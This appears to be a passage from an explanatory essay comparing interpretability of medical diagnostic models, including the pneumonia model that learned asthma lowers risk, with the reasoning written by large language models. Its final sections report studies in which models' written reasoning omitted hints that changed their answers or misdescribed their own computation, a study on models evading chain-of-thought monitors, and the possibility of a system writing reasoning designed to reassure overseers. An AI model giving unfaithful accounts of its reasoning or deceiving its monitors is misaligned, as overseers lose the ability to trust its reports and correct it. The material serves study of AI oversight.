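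Short models also reduce the chance of a data-entry error. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 73%, compared with 30% for the 36 items of the Leeds program and 7% for the seven findings of the chest pain instrument.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Even when a model is readable, the person reading it must be able to spot what is wrong with it. In the experiment on estimating fetal age, explanations built into the model did not significantly improve clinicians' decisions. Rudin gives two main reasons for wanting interpretability, high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and the record supports the second more clearly.

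Most clinical AI has not followed her advice. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* reports that explanations produced after the fact still dominate. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes these methods as unstable, often unfaithful to the model and not tested enough in clinics.

### The dispute over explaining single decisions

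Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but deny that current methods can justify trusting a single decision. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. By their summary of it, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor may assume that the model recognised the kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same area.

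A test of heat maps supports this argument. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes how researchers compared seven heat-map methods with human experts at locating signs of ten conditions on X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the study, said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Other critics worry that such explanations leave readers with a false impression of understanding, which Babic and colleagues called "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec.

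Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument of Ghassemi and colleagues applies mainly to images. A doctor can interpret a patient's blood glucose but not a single pixel. A doctor who learns that glucose and body weight drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense, and can report strange reasons to the developers, who may then discover a fault that affects many patients.

This reply is plausible but has little evidence. The clinicians in Pavia saw bar charts of this kind and still accepted most of the wrong predictions, although the study had no comparison group. A wrong prediction can also come with a sensible reason. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

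*Believing in black boxes* (McCoy and colleagues, 2021) makes a different objection, that AI needs good trials more than it needs explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Cinà and colleagues answer that developers can provide both trials and explanations, and that an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. They also point out that an AI can become unreliable when the data it receives change, so a successful trial doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

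The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues write that explanations cannot replace rigorous testing but defend them as an additional safeguard. They argue that the misuse of explanations is no more a reason to abandon them than researchers' misuse of p-values is a reason to abandon significance tests. This argument supports research on explanations better than it supports the American exemption, under which a product is exempt from device regulation partly because a doctor can review its advice. FDA recommends that companies describe how they tested exempt software, but that is weaker than having a regulator examine the tests.

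### The pneumonia model

The best-known success of a readable model came from inspecting it before doctors used it. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die, so that doctors could treat them at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method they tried. A less accurate program learned readable rules from the same data, including the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

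Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that patients with asthma really did die less often, because hospitals treated them quickly and aggressively. If doctors had followed the model and sent them home, these patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, reasons that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The team might have found a way to remove it, but they didn't know what other harmful patterns the network contained, so they decided it was too risky for real patients and chose a simpler statistical model.

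Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a generalised additive model. Like GLADYS, it adds up contributions to the log odds:

log odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, and each *f* is a curve that the model learns from the data. GLADYS gave a finding a fixed weight, but a curve can show risk rising slowly with age and then faster. Some terms combine two variables. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe the model as having 56 components, each of which a person can view on a graph.

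The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and others like it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that a history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. *GAM Changer* describes a sudden rise in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87, and a lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger. The two black-box models contained the same age pattern, but it was harder to detect.

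A readable model is also easier to change. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates a tool that lets a user flatten the asthma term, so that the model treats patients with asthma as having average risk. The correction is cautious, because their risk without intensive treatment may well be above average.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that such edits to odd-looking terms leave the main problem in place. The model still estimates how likely patients are to survive with normal hospital care, but the doctors needed to know how likely they were to survive at home.

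Some of the resulting errors would look reasonable on a graph. Suppose 3% of patients with diabetes and 2% of other patients die with hospital care, but 9% and 3% would die at home. The model would show that diabetes raises the risk, as any doctor would expect, so nobody would think to edit that term. Yet a patient with diabetes who was sent home would be three times as likely to die as the model predicts.

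Caruana also notes that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally receive. The model was dangerous because of the plan to use it to decide which patients to send home. Someone who read all 56 graphs without knowing about that plan could have considered the asthma pattern true and interesting.

Developers and auditors are therefore better placed than doctors to find this kind of fault. They can ask where the data came from and how a hospital will use the predictions. A doctor might also notice that asthma had lowered a patient's risk score, but doctors would have to notice it for every such patient, while correcting the model once protects everyone. An auditor who spent ten minutes on each of the 56 components would finish in about nine hours, whereas spending one minute on the explanation for each of the 14,199 patients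 would take 237 hours.

The asthma case is only one example. Readers noticed the pattern because it contradicted common medical knowledge, and nobody knows how many less obvious faults they missed. Measuring that would require an experiment in which auditors search for planted faults in readable and unreadable models.

### Reasoning written by general AI systems

Users of a large language model can usually read the text it generates, which often includes step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Some influences on the answer may never appear in this text, and the model has no short list of curves to inspect instead.

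Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it.

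In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and whether the second is further south than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same model can therefore look quite unfaithful in one test and almost perfectly faithful in another, so a faithfulness percentage means little without a description of the test.

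Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of how it reached an answer with its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described the carry-the-one method taught in school, which did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

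Other evidence supports reading a model's reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. The hints in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were easy to use, so the models had no need to write about them. If this explanation is right, written reasoning should reveal more about a long calculation than about a diagnosis that a model can recognise at once. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all these experiments, so the percentages may no longer hold.

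People can sometimes check an answer without trusting the reasoning behind it. A programmer can run tests on code that an AI has written, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. A recommendation to operate on a patient has no such test, so the overseer relies more on the explanation and has fewer ways to find out whether it is faithful.

### Differences that weaken the comparison

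The early diagnostic programs offered fixed displays or a few set commands, but a user can ask a language model any question. A doctor can ask for the evidence against a diagnosis, or for the finding that would change the advice. This might prevent some of the over-reliance that one-sided explanations cause. It could also increase over-reliance, because language models, unlike the Leeds program, are trained partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give high ratings to arguments that merely sound convincing.

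The person who reads an AI model's reasoning may also have a different job from a clinician's. Nearly all the evidence from medicine concerns clinicians who had to decide about a patient, often with little time. An AI company can have trained staff spend hours examining a sample of a model's reasoning, or have another program read all of it. Automation bias among tired junior doctors is weak evidence about either arrangement. But a monitoring program makes its own errors, and the people who rely on its warnings may come to ignore them, as doctors do with drug alerts.

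Specialists could often outperform the early diagnostic programs, so they knew enough to correct them. But an overseer who is less accurate than the AI will usually be wrong when the two disagree. Human review can still be worthwhile if it catches the rare errors that do the most damage, but the overseer has to be able to recognise those particular errors.

The medical studies also cover only accidental errors. MYCIN could have a bad rule, but it could not hide that rule from a doctor who typed WHY. People who worry about advanced AI also want to detect systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and such a system might write reasoning designed to reassure its readers. Experiments in which doctors missed accidental errors suggest that people would find deliberate ones at least as hard to catch, but none of those experiments tested this.
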